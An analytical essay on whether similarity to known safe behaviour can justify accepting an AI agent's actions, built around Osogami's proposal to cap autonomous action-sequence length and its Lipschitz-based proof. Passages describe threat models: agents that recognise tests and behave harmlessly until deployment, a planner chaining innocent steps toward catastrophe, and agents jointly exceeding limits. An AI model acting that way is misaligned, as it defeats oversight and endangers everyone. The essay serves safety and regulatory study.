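# Whether similarity to known safe behaviour can justify accepting an AI's behaviour

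## What is a similarity-based safety criterion, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A similarity-based safety criterion is a rule that accepts an action, a plan or a whole system because it is similar enough to one already known to be safe. Suppose an engineer has watched 20-tonne lorries cross a bridge for ten years without any sign of strain, and now lets a 21-tonne lorry cross for the first time. The engineer is relying on the record of safe crossings, on weight as the way to compare the new crossing with the old ones, and on a judgement that one extra tonne is a small enough difference.

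Takayuki Osogami, of IBM Research in Tokyo, put this idea in a general form for AI in the position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). He calls an option *acceptable* when its risk is low enough to allow, and *strongly acceptable* when it and every option near it are acceptable. The options that people already know to be strongly acceptable make up the reference set, Z0. The *distance*, d, is the chosen measure of how different two options are, and the tolerance, ε, is how far an option may be from the reference set and still pass. For the bridge, Z0 contains the crossings at up to 20 tonnes, d is the difference in tonnes, and ε is one tonne.

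### Why judge actions and not the state of the world

Osogami considers AI agents, which are programs, now mostly built around large language models, that carry out a series of operations in pursuit of a goal. He is concerned with human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, and the usual ways of checking a product are poorly suited to harms of that kind. A real-world trial could cause the catastrophe it was meant to rule out. A trial in an artificial setting may prove little, since a capable agent might recognise the test and behave harmlessly until it ends, or behave harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time its makers have deployed it.

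Researchers who want a guarantee without such trials usually start from a mathematical model of sequential decisions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which an agent has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The *state* is the whole arrangement at one moment, including where the agent is and whether the vase is intact. An *action* is a single thing the agent can do, such as step forward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "with the vase straight ahead, step left nine times in ten". A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, a reward for each step and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. If the agent is in front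 of the vase and steps forward, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there.

In this model, whether an action is safe depends on the state the agent is in. A step forward is harmless in an empty corridor but breaks a vase that is in the way. Researchers therefore mark certain states, or pairs of state and action, as unsafe. They have little reason to mark an action as unsafe in every state, because a designer can leave that action out of the agent's options.

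That works for vases, but Osogami argues that it does not work for extinction. Nobody has a list of the conditions that lead to irreversible catastrophe, so we don't know which features of the world to watch, and watching all of them is impossible. The agent also sees very little of the world it acts on. Research on language agents includes this limit in its models. For example, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) treats such an agent as working in a partially observable Markov decision process, where it chooses each action based on its past observations, rewards and actions, without access to the state.

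Actions are easier to observe than states. The developer fixes the set of possible actions when building the agent, and the agent can record each action it takes. Osogami therefore removes the state from the problem in stages. The chance of ending in a bad state after T actions depends on the last action and the state just before it. That state depends in turn on the previous state and action, and so on back to the start, so the chance can be expressed in terms of the initial state and the full list of actions. Since nobody can observe the initial state either, he drops it and requires the list of actions to be acceptable whatever the initial state was. This leaves only the *action sequence*, the ordered list of actions an agent takes without human intervention.

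Osogami concedes that this may sound overly conservative. He answers that the starting point may matter little in practice, and points to *ergodic* processes, which settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they begin. He also grants that real environments are generally not ergodic. This concession is significant because an ergodic process, in the ordinary sense of the term, eventually returns to every state it can be in, while an irreversible catastrophe prevents any return to earlier states. The analogy is therefore weakest for the harms he is worried about.

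Another drawback is that the criterion discards everything the agent has observed, as well as the state. An order to sell a block of shares has the same log entry on a quiet morning as in a market panic.

The main alternative was the *impact measure*, which penalises an agent for the difference between the state it brings about and a baseline state, such as the world if it had done nothing. To apply an impact measure, someone must be able to define and observe the state. Osogami's criterion compares an agent's actions with other actions, so applying it requires only a log of the actions.

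His complaint about observation is a little too strong, though. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising an AI for changing them. Nobody has to measure these quantities precisely, because the AI uses its own best estimate of its effect on them. But this makes the scheme's safety depend on the world model of the AI whose safety is in question. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, find that every such proposal needs a predictive model of the world, along with a baseline and a measure of impact. Impact measures are also not used to control working language agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects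 of these agents at evaluation time, for example by having a second language model imitate the real tools. An agent that can recognise a test is least likely to reveal unsafe behaviour during one.

### What Osogami compares

Osogami tries the same pattern of reasoning on the computation that goes into a model, the model's outputs and its actions.

Computation is the most familiar of these. Suppose we know from experience that models trained with at most 10^24 floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) are strongly acceptable. If we measure distance by the difference in the exponent and set the tolerance at one, every model trained with up to 10^25 operations becomes acceptable. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as the threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The criterion assumes that a little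 more training computation brings only a little more risk. Osogami thinks this is a fair approximation for language models of the standard design, whose performance rises with computation in a well-studied way.

He thinks it fails for agents that get much of their ability from computation at the time of use, for instance by searching through many possible plans before acting. Two such agents with identical training budgets can differ enormously in ability. Counting the computation at the time of use does not fix the rule, because it is unclear where one run ends and another begins. An agent may store the results of one search and use them in the next. It may also train itself on the good plans it finds, and then reach the same plans with hardly any search. And if many people run copies of the same agent, each within its budget, the chance grows that one copy finds a loophole that solves the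 task by breaking a constraint that mattered.

The second candidate is the agent's output distribution, which gives the probability of each possible output for a given input, such as a prompt. A new agent would pass if, for every possible input, its probabilities stayed within ε of those of an agent with a good record. An advantage of this criterion is that it doesn't depend on how either agent was built. Developers already do something similar when they fine-tune a language model and penalise it for drifting from the earlier version, so that it keeps its existing skills.

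The criterion is hard to check because it must hold "for every possible input". There can be infinitely many inputs, and Osogami sees no clear way to find the one on which the two agents differ most. Averaging over typical inputs would be feasible, but the agents can look very similar on average while behaving completely differently on one prompt in a billion. That prompt may be the only one that matters when the concern is a very rare event with enormous consequences.

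So Osogami settles on action sequences. An action is an operation that affects something outside the agent, such as a call to an external program or a web search. The reasoning that leads up to it does not count, however long it takes. Osogami mentions dynamic time warping as a way to compare two sequences in detail. It lines up sequences that run at different speeds before measuring how far apart they are. But he expects a much cruder distance, the difference in length, to be more widely usable.

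This gives his simplest rule, which allows agents to take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever state they start in. For example, if the evidence covers sequences of up to 1,000 actions, an agent may take 1,001. A human then has to step in before a new sequence begins. An agent that has not finished its task can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

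The rule puts no condition on what the additional action is. Osogami accepts this because he assumes that developers have already removed from the agent's repertoire any action that is harmful under normal conditions. His concern is that a strong planner can choose many innocent-looking steps that together push the world into a condition where the next innocent-looking step does great damage. He considers a few actions together not much different from single actions, and their risk still low. He says that nobody can be certain about thousands or millions of optimised actions, and that the law should prohibit them.

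When agents work together, counting each agent's actions separately can also mislead. Say one agent collects information in 600 steps and hands the result to another, which acts on it for 600 more. Each stays under a limit of 1,000 steps, but together they carry out a plan of 1,200. Osogami proposes recording all the agents' actions in a single *action graph*, whose links show which actions built on which. The same rule then applies to the graph's size, so graphs of N actions are acceptable once all graphs of N−1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller could keep this count, or the agents could report their actions to one another. If agents collaborate by accident, with no channel between them, nobody can draw the graph, and Osogami says he has no solution for this case.

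### The regulatory form

A regulation of this type specifies Z0, d and ε. Osogami proposes that scientists advise on the choice and governments write it into rules. A developer would submit the agent's action space (everything it can do), its autonomy limit (the most actions it may take before a human must step in) and the evidence that it is safe up to that limit. For an agent that books travel, the developer might list searching, reserving and paying as the possible actions, set a limit of 30, and attach the records of several thousand supervised bookings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related proposal, a certificate of autonomy issued by a third party. Osogami's version differs in that the permission is a number, which increases only as the safety record grows.

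He writes that a cap on the length of action sequences is neither new nor sufficient, and he offers it as a baseline for others to improve on. He leaves open how to make sure that an agent stops at its limit. He also leaves open what should count as one action, which matters a great deal when a single action can launch a program that does ten thousand things. He accepts that the cap would slow the spread of autonomous agents, and says that this is its purpose. He argues that people usually catch their mistakes before they grow because people are slow and work on a small scale, and that agents have neither limitation.

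### A reason or a convenience?

Everything so far presupposes some connection between distance and danger. To supply one, Osogami assumes that there is a *risk function*, g0, whose value is zero or less for every acceptable option and above zero for every other. Nobody knows this function. He assumes only that it obeys a *Lipschitz condition*, meaning that risk changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of distance. On the bridge, the condition might be that each extra tonne adds at most one unit of stress. If the stress at 20 tonnes is two units below the limit, a gap called the *safety margin*, the engineer can know without a trial that the stress at 21 tonnes is still at least one unit below. Given the condition and a reference set with enough margin, a short proof shows that everything within the tolerance is acceptable.

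Osogami calls the assumption minimal because nothing can be inferred about an unknown function without assuming something, but it is still an assumption about the world. Although he describes the action sequence as a "practical compromise", he treats closeness as evidence of safety, since he says that an option chosen within the tolerance is guaranteed to be acceptable under his assumptions. A person could adopt his limit on actions without believing the assumption, because the limit is easy to state and enforce. Similarly, a town may set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour because drivers can read the sign and the police can check it, while everyone understands that the danger doesn't start at 51.

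The question is whether closeness to known safe behaviour is a reason to accept an AI's new behaviour or only a convenient place to draw a line. The difference matters in practice. Closeness gives the engineer a reason to trust the 21-tonne crossing, because the physics of bridges ties weight to stress. Someone who eats a wild mushroom because it looks almost exactly like an edible one has no such reason, however carefully they compared the two, because poison does not vary smoothly with appearance.

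## What does the formal argument prove?

Osogami's proof assumes that the case at hand is like the bridge, not the mushroom. The proof is one line long, so almost everything worth checking is in its premises.

### The proof

Osogami gives the argument in an appendix, for an option z that may be a training set-up, an agent or an action sequence. The option is acceptable exactly when g0(z) ≤ 0, where g0 is the unknown risk function. He assumes a metric d that gives the distance between any two options. This distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero only between an option and itself. Going through a third option is never shorter than going directly.

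The Lipschitz condition links the two. Osogami assumes that g0 is 1-Lipschitz, which means that for any two options z and z′

|g0(z) − g0(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′).

The last premise is that every option z0 in the reference set has a safety margin of at least ε, so g0(z0) ≤ −ε. Now take any z within ε of some z0. Its risk can exceed the risk of z0 by at most the distance between them, so

g0(z) ≤ g0(z0) + d(z, z0) ≤ −ε + ε = 0,

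and z is acceptable.

The result covers every option within the tolerance. It needs to, because Osogami expects people to choose the accepted option that scores highest on some objective, and that search can easily end on an odd option at the edge of what the rule allows. A statement about typical options would give little protection there. For the same reason, a single exception to the Lipschitz condition can cause harm if it scores best.

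### Why the margin alone is not enough

Suppose engineers have tested a robot at 0.6 metres per second and found a safety margin of 0.4. They measure distance by the difference in speed and set the tolerance at 0.4 metres per second. The rule then lets the robot run at 1.0 metres per second. The test did not measure how risk changes with speed, so the robot may or may not be safe at 1.0, as two possible risk functions show.

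| Speed v (m/s) | g0(v) = v − 1.0 | g0(v) = 2(v − 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If g0(v) = v − 1.0, every speed up to 1.0 is safe. If g0(v) = 2(v − 0.8), only speeds up to 0.8 are safe. Both functions equal −0.4 at a speed of 0.6, so the engineers cannot determine which robot they have by measuring risk at that speed alone, however accurately they measure it. The steeper function does not contradict the proof, because it rises by two units per metre per second and so breaks the 1-Lipschitz premise. In general, if risk rises by at most L units per unit of distance, a margin of m guarantees safety within a radius of m/L. With the margin of 0.4 here, the radius is 0.4 for the gentler function and 0.2 for the steeper one.

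The margin means little without the rate, because the units of g0 are arbitrary. Halving the steeper function gives v − 0.8, which still marks the same speeds as acceptable. The margin at 0.6 falls to 0.2 and the rate falls to 1, so the radius is still 0.2.

Engineers use this argument, with L stated explicitly, in safe Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that tune a machine by trying one setting after another while avoiding dangerous ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose safety depends on two known bounds, L on the rate of change and E on the measurement error. In Osogami's terms, the algorithm accepts a new setting only if the risk measured at an earlier setting, plus E, plus L times the distance between the two settings, is at most zero. The proof is nearly the same as Osogami's and shows that the algorithm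 never tries an unsafe setting if both bounds are right. With a measured margin of 0.4, an error of up to 0.1 and L = 2, the robot can go (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15 metres per second faster, for a top speed of 0.75. Osogami's version has no error term because he takes the margins in the reference set as known.

The difficulty is finding L. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or accurate simulations, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is believable. They point out that estimating L from trials on the machine does not help, because those trials would already have to be safe.

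Choosing a very large L to be careful can stop the safe set from expanding. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case constant is typically large enough to do this. A single constant also has to cover the place where risk rises fastest. If the robot's arm starts to shake in one narrow band of speeds, and risk there climbs at 20 units per metre per second, then L has to be 20 everywhere, and a margin of 0.4 shows only that speeds within 0.02 metres per second of the tested one are safe.

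An experiment by Fiedler and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when a constant of this kind is wrong. They ran an established algorithm, SafeOpt, 10,000 times on an artificial function. SafeOpt needs L and an upper bound on the function's norm, which is another measure of how rough the function is. When the bound was the true norm, no run tried an unsafe setting. When the bound was too low, 1,338 runs did, although the algorithm was configured to fail in at most one run in a hundred. The error was in the norm, not in L, but Osogami's proof depends on L in the same way, and he gives no way to estimate L for training computation or action sequences.

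### Two definitions of "strongly acceptable"

Osogami's appendix defines the reference set in two different ways. Under the first, which I will call the neighbour definition, an option is strongly acceptable if all its neighbours within ε are acceptable. Under the second, the margin definition, the reference set consists of options whose risk is at most −ε.

Under the neighbour definition, the similarity criterion is true by definition, because calling z0 strongly acceptable means that everything within ε of it is acceptable. The proof needs no Lipschitz condition, and g0 could change abruptly everywhere else.

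The margin definition does need smoothness, because without it the robot's risk could be −0.4 at 0.6 metres per second and +5 at 0.61. With smoothness, the margin definition implies the neighbour definition, as the one-line proof shows. The reverse does not hold. Suppose g0 is −0.01 everywhere and ε is 0.4. Every option is then acceptable and has only acceptable neighbours, but none has a margin of 0.4, so the margin definition leaves the reference set empty even though no option is dangerous.

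The choice of definition affects what engineers have to show. If they measure the robot's braking distance at a speed of 0.6, they learn how it brakes at that speed. The neighbour definition also requires them to know how it behaves at 0.7, 0.9 and every other speed up to 1.0, and if they already knew that, they wouldn't need the criterion. Smoothness lets them use a test at one speed to support a claim about nearby speeds.

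The same problem affects the rule on length, which permits T actions based on evidence about T−1. With a tolerance of one action, the neighbours of a sequence of T−1 actions include sequences of T actions. Under the neighbour definition, the evidence for allowing T actions must therefore already show that T actions are acceptable. Only the margin definition lets the rule permit something not already known to be safe, and it relies on smoothness to do so.

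### Is the assumption minimal?

Osogami is right that some assumption is necessary, and Fiedler and colleagues make the same point about safe optimisation. But the proof needs a weaker assumption than the Lipschitz condition he calls minimal. A sudden fall in risk does no harm, so the assumption only has to limit how much risk can rise from a reference option to its neighbours.

The limit on how much risk can rise need not be proportional to distance either. Fiedler and colleagues observe that their argument still works for any continuous, strictly increasing function of distance that starts at zero. For example, if risk can rise by as much as the square root of the distance, a margin of 0.4 covers a radius of 0.16, and a margin of 0.1 covers only 0.01.

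Osogami correctly notes in a footnote that setting the constant at 1 loses no generality, because one can always redefine the distance. Suppose each metre per second counts as two units of distance for the steeper robot. A speed of 1.0 is then 0.8 units from 0.6, which is outside the tolerance of 0.4. The rule accepts speeds only up to 0.8, as it should. But whoever rescales the distance has to know that the factor is two. A regulator who writes "difference in metres per second, tolerance 0.4" has assumed a rate of at most 1, perhaps without noticing.

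Redefining the distance can also make the assumption empty. Take any risk function at all, and let the distance between two options be the difference in their risk, |g0(z) − g0(z′)|. The function is now 1-Lipschitz automatically, because the two sides of the inequality are the same. (Two different options with equal risk are at distance zero, so strictly this is a pseudo-metric.)

In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) deliberately build distances of this kind. They define the distance between two states as the largest difference, over the available actions, in the long-run reward an agent can expect, which makes the expected-reward function 1-Lipschitz. This helps in studying which states a learning program can treat alike, but it doesn't help with a safety criterion, because checking whether a new option is close would require knowing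 its risk. In the mushroom example, risk would vary smoothly if distance meant difference in toxin content, but the forager would need a laboratory to measure that distance.

The identity metric, at the other extreme, puts any two different options at distance 1. Le Lan and colleagues show that every bounded function is Lipschitz under this metric, so the assumption holds whenever risk is bounded. But if risk runs from −1 to 9, the constant is 10, and even the largest possible margin covers a radius of only 0.1. No other option lies within that radius, so the rule never accepts anything new.

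One can also keep the distance fixed and adjust the risk function g0, since Osogami requires only that it have the right sign. For example, g0 could assign each acceptable option minus half its distance to the nearest unacceptable one, and each unacceptable option half its distance to the nearest acceptable one. This function is 1-Lipschitz whatever distance is used, and it has the right signs provided that no unacceptable option has acceptable ones arbitrarily close to it. So a suitable function exists even for mushrooms compared by appearance, but the edible mushroom has almost no margin under it because a deadly one looks nearly the same.

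The assumption therefore has content only if people define distance and risk independently of each other. On the bridge, weight and stress in the steel are separate quantities, and engineers can find out how stress depends on weight. For an AI agent, risk might be the probability of a catastrophe minus the highest probability that society will allow, and distance might be the number of extra actions. The Lipschitz condition is then a factual claim about how much each extra action can raise the probability of a catastrophe, and it may be false.

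Research on fairness in machine learning faces the same difficulty. Individual fairness requires a scoring system to give similar people similar scores, a requirement stated formally as a Lipschitz condition. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, argues that the condition has substance only once someone has chosen the features and the metric, and that for some choices it is very weak. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that deciding which people are relevantly similar requires moral judgements about what fairness requires, so defining fairness by similarity would be circular.

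Räz also discusses systems that meet the condition and are still objectionable, such as one that gives every college applicant the same low score and rejects them all. Similarly, if the risk g0 is +5 everywhere, it is smooth but every option is unacceptable. Smoothness only limits how much risk differs between options, so the reference set has to establish how high the risk is. The comparison with fairness is limited because a designer can build a scoring system to meet a Lipschitz condition, whereas the risk of an agent's actions depends on the world, so a regulator can only find out whether it meets the condition.

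### What the rule on length depends on

The Lipschitz proof fits Osogami's rule on length rather badly. If distance is the difference in length, any two sequences of 1,000 actions are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires them to have exactly the same risk, even if one consists of web searches and the other of share sales. The proof could be repaired by assigning each length the risk of the most dangerous sequence of that length, and assuming that one more action raises this worst-case risk by at most a fixed amount. The safety margin would then have to hold for the most dangerous sequence as well.

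One could also defend the rule without the Lipschitz proof, or any measure of distance or rate of change, by making two assumptions about states. Suppose that no single action taken from a strongly acceptable state is catastrophic, and that any N−1 steps lead to a strongly acceptable state. Then N steps are acceptable. For example, if N is 1,001, the world is in a strongly acceptable state after 1,000 actions, so the next action is not catastrophic. The argument does not justify action 1,002, because the state after 1,001 actions may not be strongly acceptable.

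These assumptions fit Osogami's picture of a long plan that gradually makes harmless actions dangerous. How much each one claims again depends on what "strongly acceptable" means. If the term describes a state from which no single action is catastrophic, the assumption about single actions is true by definition. The only factual claim left is that 1,000 actions chosen by a capable planner never leave the world one action away from catastrophe. If the term describes a state with a safety margin, the assumption about single actions is a smoothness claim after all, because it says that one action cannot use up the margin.

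Both assumptions also depend on the state of the world, which Osogami had removed from the problem. A regulator can apply the rule with only a log of actions, but checking the assumptions takes some knowledge of the states those actions lead to. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 steps collecting passwords for the control systems of a power grid. A record of its run would show no catastrophe, but its next action could black out a country. Osogami asks for empirical evidence about shorter sequences before anyone allows longer ones. Counting runs that ended without harm would not establish the two assumptions, because the count would include the power grid run.

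## What reasons are there to expect that behaviour close to safe behaviour is safe?

Counting harmless runs cannot show that risk changes smoothly, so the Lipschitz condition needs other support. In the bridge example, physics provides it, and researchers who build controllers for cars and robots use physics in the same way. Philosophers have also discussed more general reasons for extending a judgement from one case to similar ones. If those reasons are good, they would apply to AI agents too.

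### Physical continuity

Pressing a car's brake slightly harder only slightly changes where the car will be a moment later. The laws of motion determine the size of that change, so engineers who know them can calculate the constant L instead of assuming it.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built such a calculation into a program that learns to drive by imitating people. At each moment the program chooses an action, which consists of the car's acceleration along the road and across it. They count an action as safe if the car would still have at least one way to continue without a collision, however badly the other drivers behaved. The program checks fallback manoeuvres, such as an emergency brake, against every position the other cars could reach. It scores each manoeuvre by its most dangerous moment and keeps the lowest score, w. The action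 is safe if w is zero or less, so w plays the same role as Osogami's g0, but the program can calculate w.

The program cannot check every pair of accelerations, because there are infinitely many. It divides the possible actions into boxes and calculates w at the centre of each. If the margin at the centre is m and w can change at a rate of at most γ, every action within a distance of m/γ from the centre is safe. The program accepts the box if it lies entirely within that distance and otherwise rejects it. When the learned driver proposes an action in a rejected box, the program substitutes one from the nearest accepted box.

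Geiger and Straehle derive γ from two other constants. The first, α, limits how fast the momentary danger changes as the cars move. They measure danger by the distance to the nearest obstacle, which gives α = 2. The second, β, limits how much a single time step can magnify a small difference. Over T steps a difference can grow by a factor of β^T, so

γ = α × max(1, β^T).

Suppose each step can magnify differences by 10 per cent. If the program looks ten steps ahead, a margin of 1 guarantees safety within a radius of about 0.19. At fifty steps the radius is about 0.004, and at a thousand steps, the length in Osogami's example, it is less than 10^-41, which is too small to be useful. The radius stays useful over long sequences only if the system does not magnify differences.

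Geiger and Straehle tested the program on drone recordings of about 1,500 car journeys along a straight stretch of highway. The program drove one car while the others followed their recorded paths. Its rate of crashing or leaving the road was 0.00, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for two imitation methods without the safety check. The test was easy, since the other cars could not react, and Geiger and Straehle had removed vehicles behind the program's car and excluded starting positions that were already unsafe. A variant that checks the corners of each box, without the Lipschitz bound, also scored 0.00. The result therefore supports checking fallback manoeuvres more than it supports the Lipschitz bound.

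Control researchers still make similar assumptions. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover that has to explore Mars without ever entering dangerous ground. They assume that the rover starts in a safe area and that L and the result of each move are known. The rover extends its safe area by much the same rule as in safe Bayesian optimisation, but it must also be able to reach each new spot and get back safely, which Osogami's proof does not require. The floor of a crater may be level and close to other level ground, but a rover that cannot climb out is stuck there. In tests that included real Martian terrain data, the algorithm never entered an unsafe state and found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method.

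Researchers disagree about how hard it is to obtain L. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes L is known, citing the many methods for estimating it from data. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm bound that SafeOpt needs. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a controller that estimates new local constants at every step, which makes it more cautious.

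Even with the right constant, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives a standard formula, by which (2D/ε)^d points are enough to have one within ε of every place in a d-dimensional region of diameter D. With D = 10 and ε = 1, that is 400 points for the car's two accelerations and about 4 × 10^15 for a quadcopter's state, which takes twelve numbers (position, tilt and their rates of change). *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports the same exponential growth for its method.

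Text and code present a more basic difficulty, because actions in them cannot be blended the way motor commands can. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blend a learning program's proposed action with that of a certified safe controller, and give the safe controller more weight as danger rises. This works because any blend of two permitted motor commands is also permitted. An agent working on a computer has no command halfway between deleting a customer's file and keeping it.

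The path from action to harm also differs. A car does damage through its position and speed, and mechanics limits how fast those can change. A line of code acts through a computer, which may do something different if one character changes. A persuasive message acts through a person's beliefs, and no known law limits how much rewording a sentence can change its effect on them. If an agent types a command to open a valve, physics governs how smoothly the water flows, but only after the command has determined which valve opens, and valve 17 may have nothing to do with valve 16.

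Physical continuity can support accepting an agent's action because it is similar to a known safe one when the action sets a physical quantity, such as the heating in a building, and someone has a good model of the building. Physical continuity gives no reason to think that two emails or scripts are equally safe because they look alike.

### Learning from experience

One might object that this asks for too much, since people ate bread for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry and were right to expect the next loaf to feed them. David Hume held in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that all conclusions from experience have this form, because we expect similar effects from causes that appear similar.

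If Hume is right, anyone who learns from a test must apply its result to at least some similar cases. An engineer who tests an agent on Monday and releases it on Tuesday assumes that Tuesday's runs will be like Monday's, although no two runs are identical.

Hume also saw the limits of this reasoning. Experience cannot prove that similar causes will go on having similar effects, because any argument from experience already assumes it. He remarked that nothing looks more alike than eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

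In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine credited natural selection with how well our sense of similarity works, since creatures that grouped things badly tended to die before they could reproduce. He added that science improves on the groupings we are born with. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists class it with the kangaroo.

Quine's explanation gives us a reason to trust our sense of similarity where mistakes have had time to correct it. People have dealt with food and predators for a very long time, but with AI agents for only a few years. Human extinction could not lead to this kind of correction, which depends on some people surviving the mistake.

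The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning establish a related point mathematically. David Wolpert proved an influential version in "The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms" (1996). Suppose a developer knows that one action sequence is safe and wants to predict whether three others are. Each may be safe or unsafe, so there are eight possible patterns. If the developer predicts that all three are safe because they resemble the first, an average of 1.5 predictions will be correct across the eight patterns, the same as if the developer predicts that all three are unsafe. Resemblance is therefore useless for prediction if every pattern is equally likely. It helps only if some patterns are more likely than others, and the developer cannot learn which ones are from the one tested sequence.

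These arguments support Osogami's remark that some assumption is unavoidable, but not the assumption he chose. One regulator might treat sequences as similarly safe if they have similar lengths, and another if they use the same tools. Both would be learning from experience, but they would disagree about many agents. Nelson Goodman observed that any two things are alike in countless ways, which makes it harder to choose which similarities should count.

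There is some experimental evidence on how well safe behaviour carries over to similar cases. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on some tasks to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that pursued only the task. They then measured how far the agents departed from their teacher's behaviour on other tasks. The first two rows below are from a simulated quadcopter that flies to a target, where the safe teacher avoids forbidden areas. The last two are from a small language model that handles customer records in a simulated browser, where the teacher is GPT-5.2 with or without safety instructions.

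| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, safe teacher | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model, safe teacher | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Language model, teacher that ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

Within each pair, the agents did about equally well on their training tasks, but the agents with safe teachers did much worse than their counterparts on new tasks.

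Slutzky and colleagues compare controllers by their Lipschitz constants, which measure how fast a controller can change as its task changes. Suppose a quadcopter's target moves one metre to the left. A pilot who ignores safety shifts the path slightly. But if the direct route now crosses a forbidden area, a careful pilot has to fly around it, which changes the path a great deal. For a class of linear control systems, they prove that the best safe controller can change with the task arbitrarily faster than the best controller that ignores safety. The proof does not show that the safe controller has the larger constant for every system in the class, but it consistently did in their simulations.

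The experiment counts against the natural inference that an agent that has learned to behave safely on some tasks will also behave safely on similar ones. It does not refute Osogami, whose condition limits how fast risk changes with the action, whereas these constants describe how fast the right action changes with the task. A departure from the safe teacher may also be harmless.

### Treating like cases alike

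Suppose a regulator licenses one agent and refuses a licence to another that is nearly identical. The second agent's developer can fairly complain, because like cases should be treated alike. This principle would give the regulator a reason to rely on similarity even without knowing how risk varies.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this principle into the Lipschitz condition of individual fairness. A scoring system M gives each person x a probability for every possible outcome. With d as the distance between two people and D as the distance between their sets of probabilities, the condition is

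D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Fleisher illustrates the condition with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores but differ in family wealth. The distance between them excludes wealth and is 0.01. If the system gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7, their treatment differs by 0.2, and the system violates the condition.

The argument depends on the distance measure d. Dwork and colleagues say that d should ideally capture who is truly similar for the task at hand, and that justifying access to such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They expect that a regulator would typically impose the measure or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Osogami similarly expects governments to choose the distance for AI agents.

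Fleisher supports his charge of circularity by comparing two universities whose admissions systems take race into account. The first system learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second learned from a university that adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For each system, someone could construct a distance under which it treats similar people similarly. We need a moral judgement to tell the two systems apart, and the distance cannot provide one. Fleisher accepts that a distance may still be useful for combining judgements people have already made.

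Whether two action sequences carry similar risks is a question of fact, unlike whether family wealth should matter in admissions, which is a moral question. How much risk society should allow is also a moral question, but a regulator can settle that separately. A distance designed for safety therefore need not be circular, and evidence could in principle show that it is wrong.

Evidence of a violation is much easier to find for fairness than for Osogami's condition. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure to be individually fair should produce finite evidence of unfairness. In the admissions example, the two applicants' scores are enough. Showing that Osogami's condition fails would require comparing the risks of two action sequences, and nobody can look up the probability that a sequence ends in catastrophe.

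Consistency also isn't evidence that either agent is safe. If the first licence was a mistake, licensing the second agent would repeat it. The regulator could instead treat the two developers equally by withdrawing the first licence.

The principle also conflicts with any fixed limit. Fleisher cites an argument by B. Johnson and Jordan (2018) that treating like cases alike, when expressed through a distance, rules out sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. The same argument applies to an autonomy limit. If a regulator considers sequences of 1,001 and 1,002 actions nearly alike, say 0.01 apart, the condition requires the same verdict for both, because the usual distance between a certain yes and a certain no is 1. The same holds for 1,002 and 1,003, and for every pair after that. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by using probabilities, so that an applicant's chances can fall gradually,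 but a regulator can hardly give an agent a 60 per cent chance of a licence.

### Knowledge and its margin for error

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) takes a different approach. It argues that a person knows something only if it is also true in the cases that the person could not tell apart from the actual one. Suppose a bridge can carry up to 25 tonnes, and a guard who judges lorries by eye cannot tell apart two lorries whose weights differ by two tonnes or less. A lorry of 24 tonnes arrives and the guard believes, correctly, that it can cross. But the guard would have believed the same about a lorry of 26 tonnes, so the correct belief was partly luck and does not count as knowledge under this principle.

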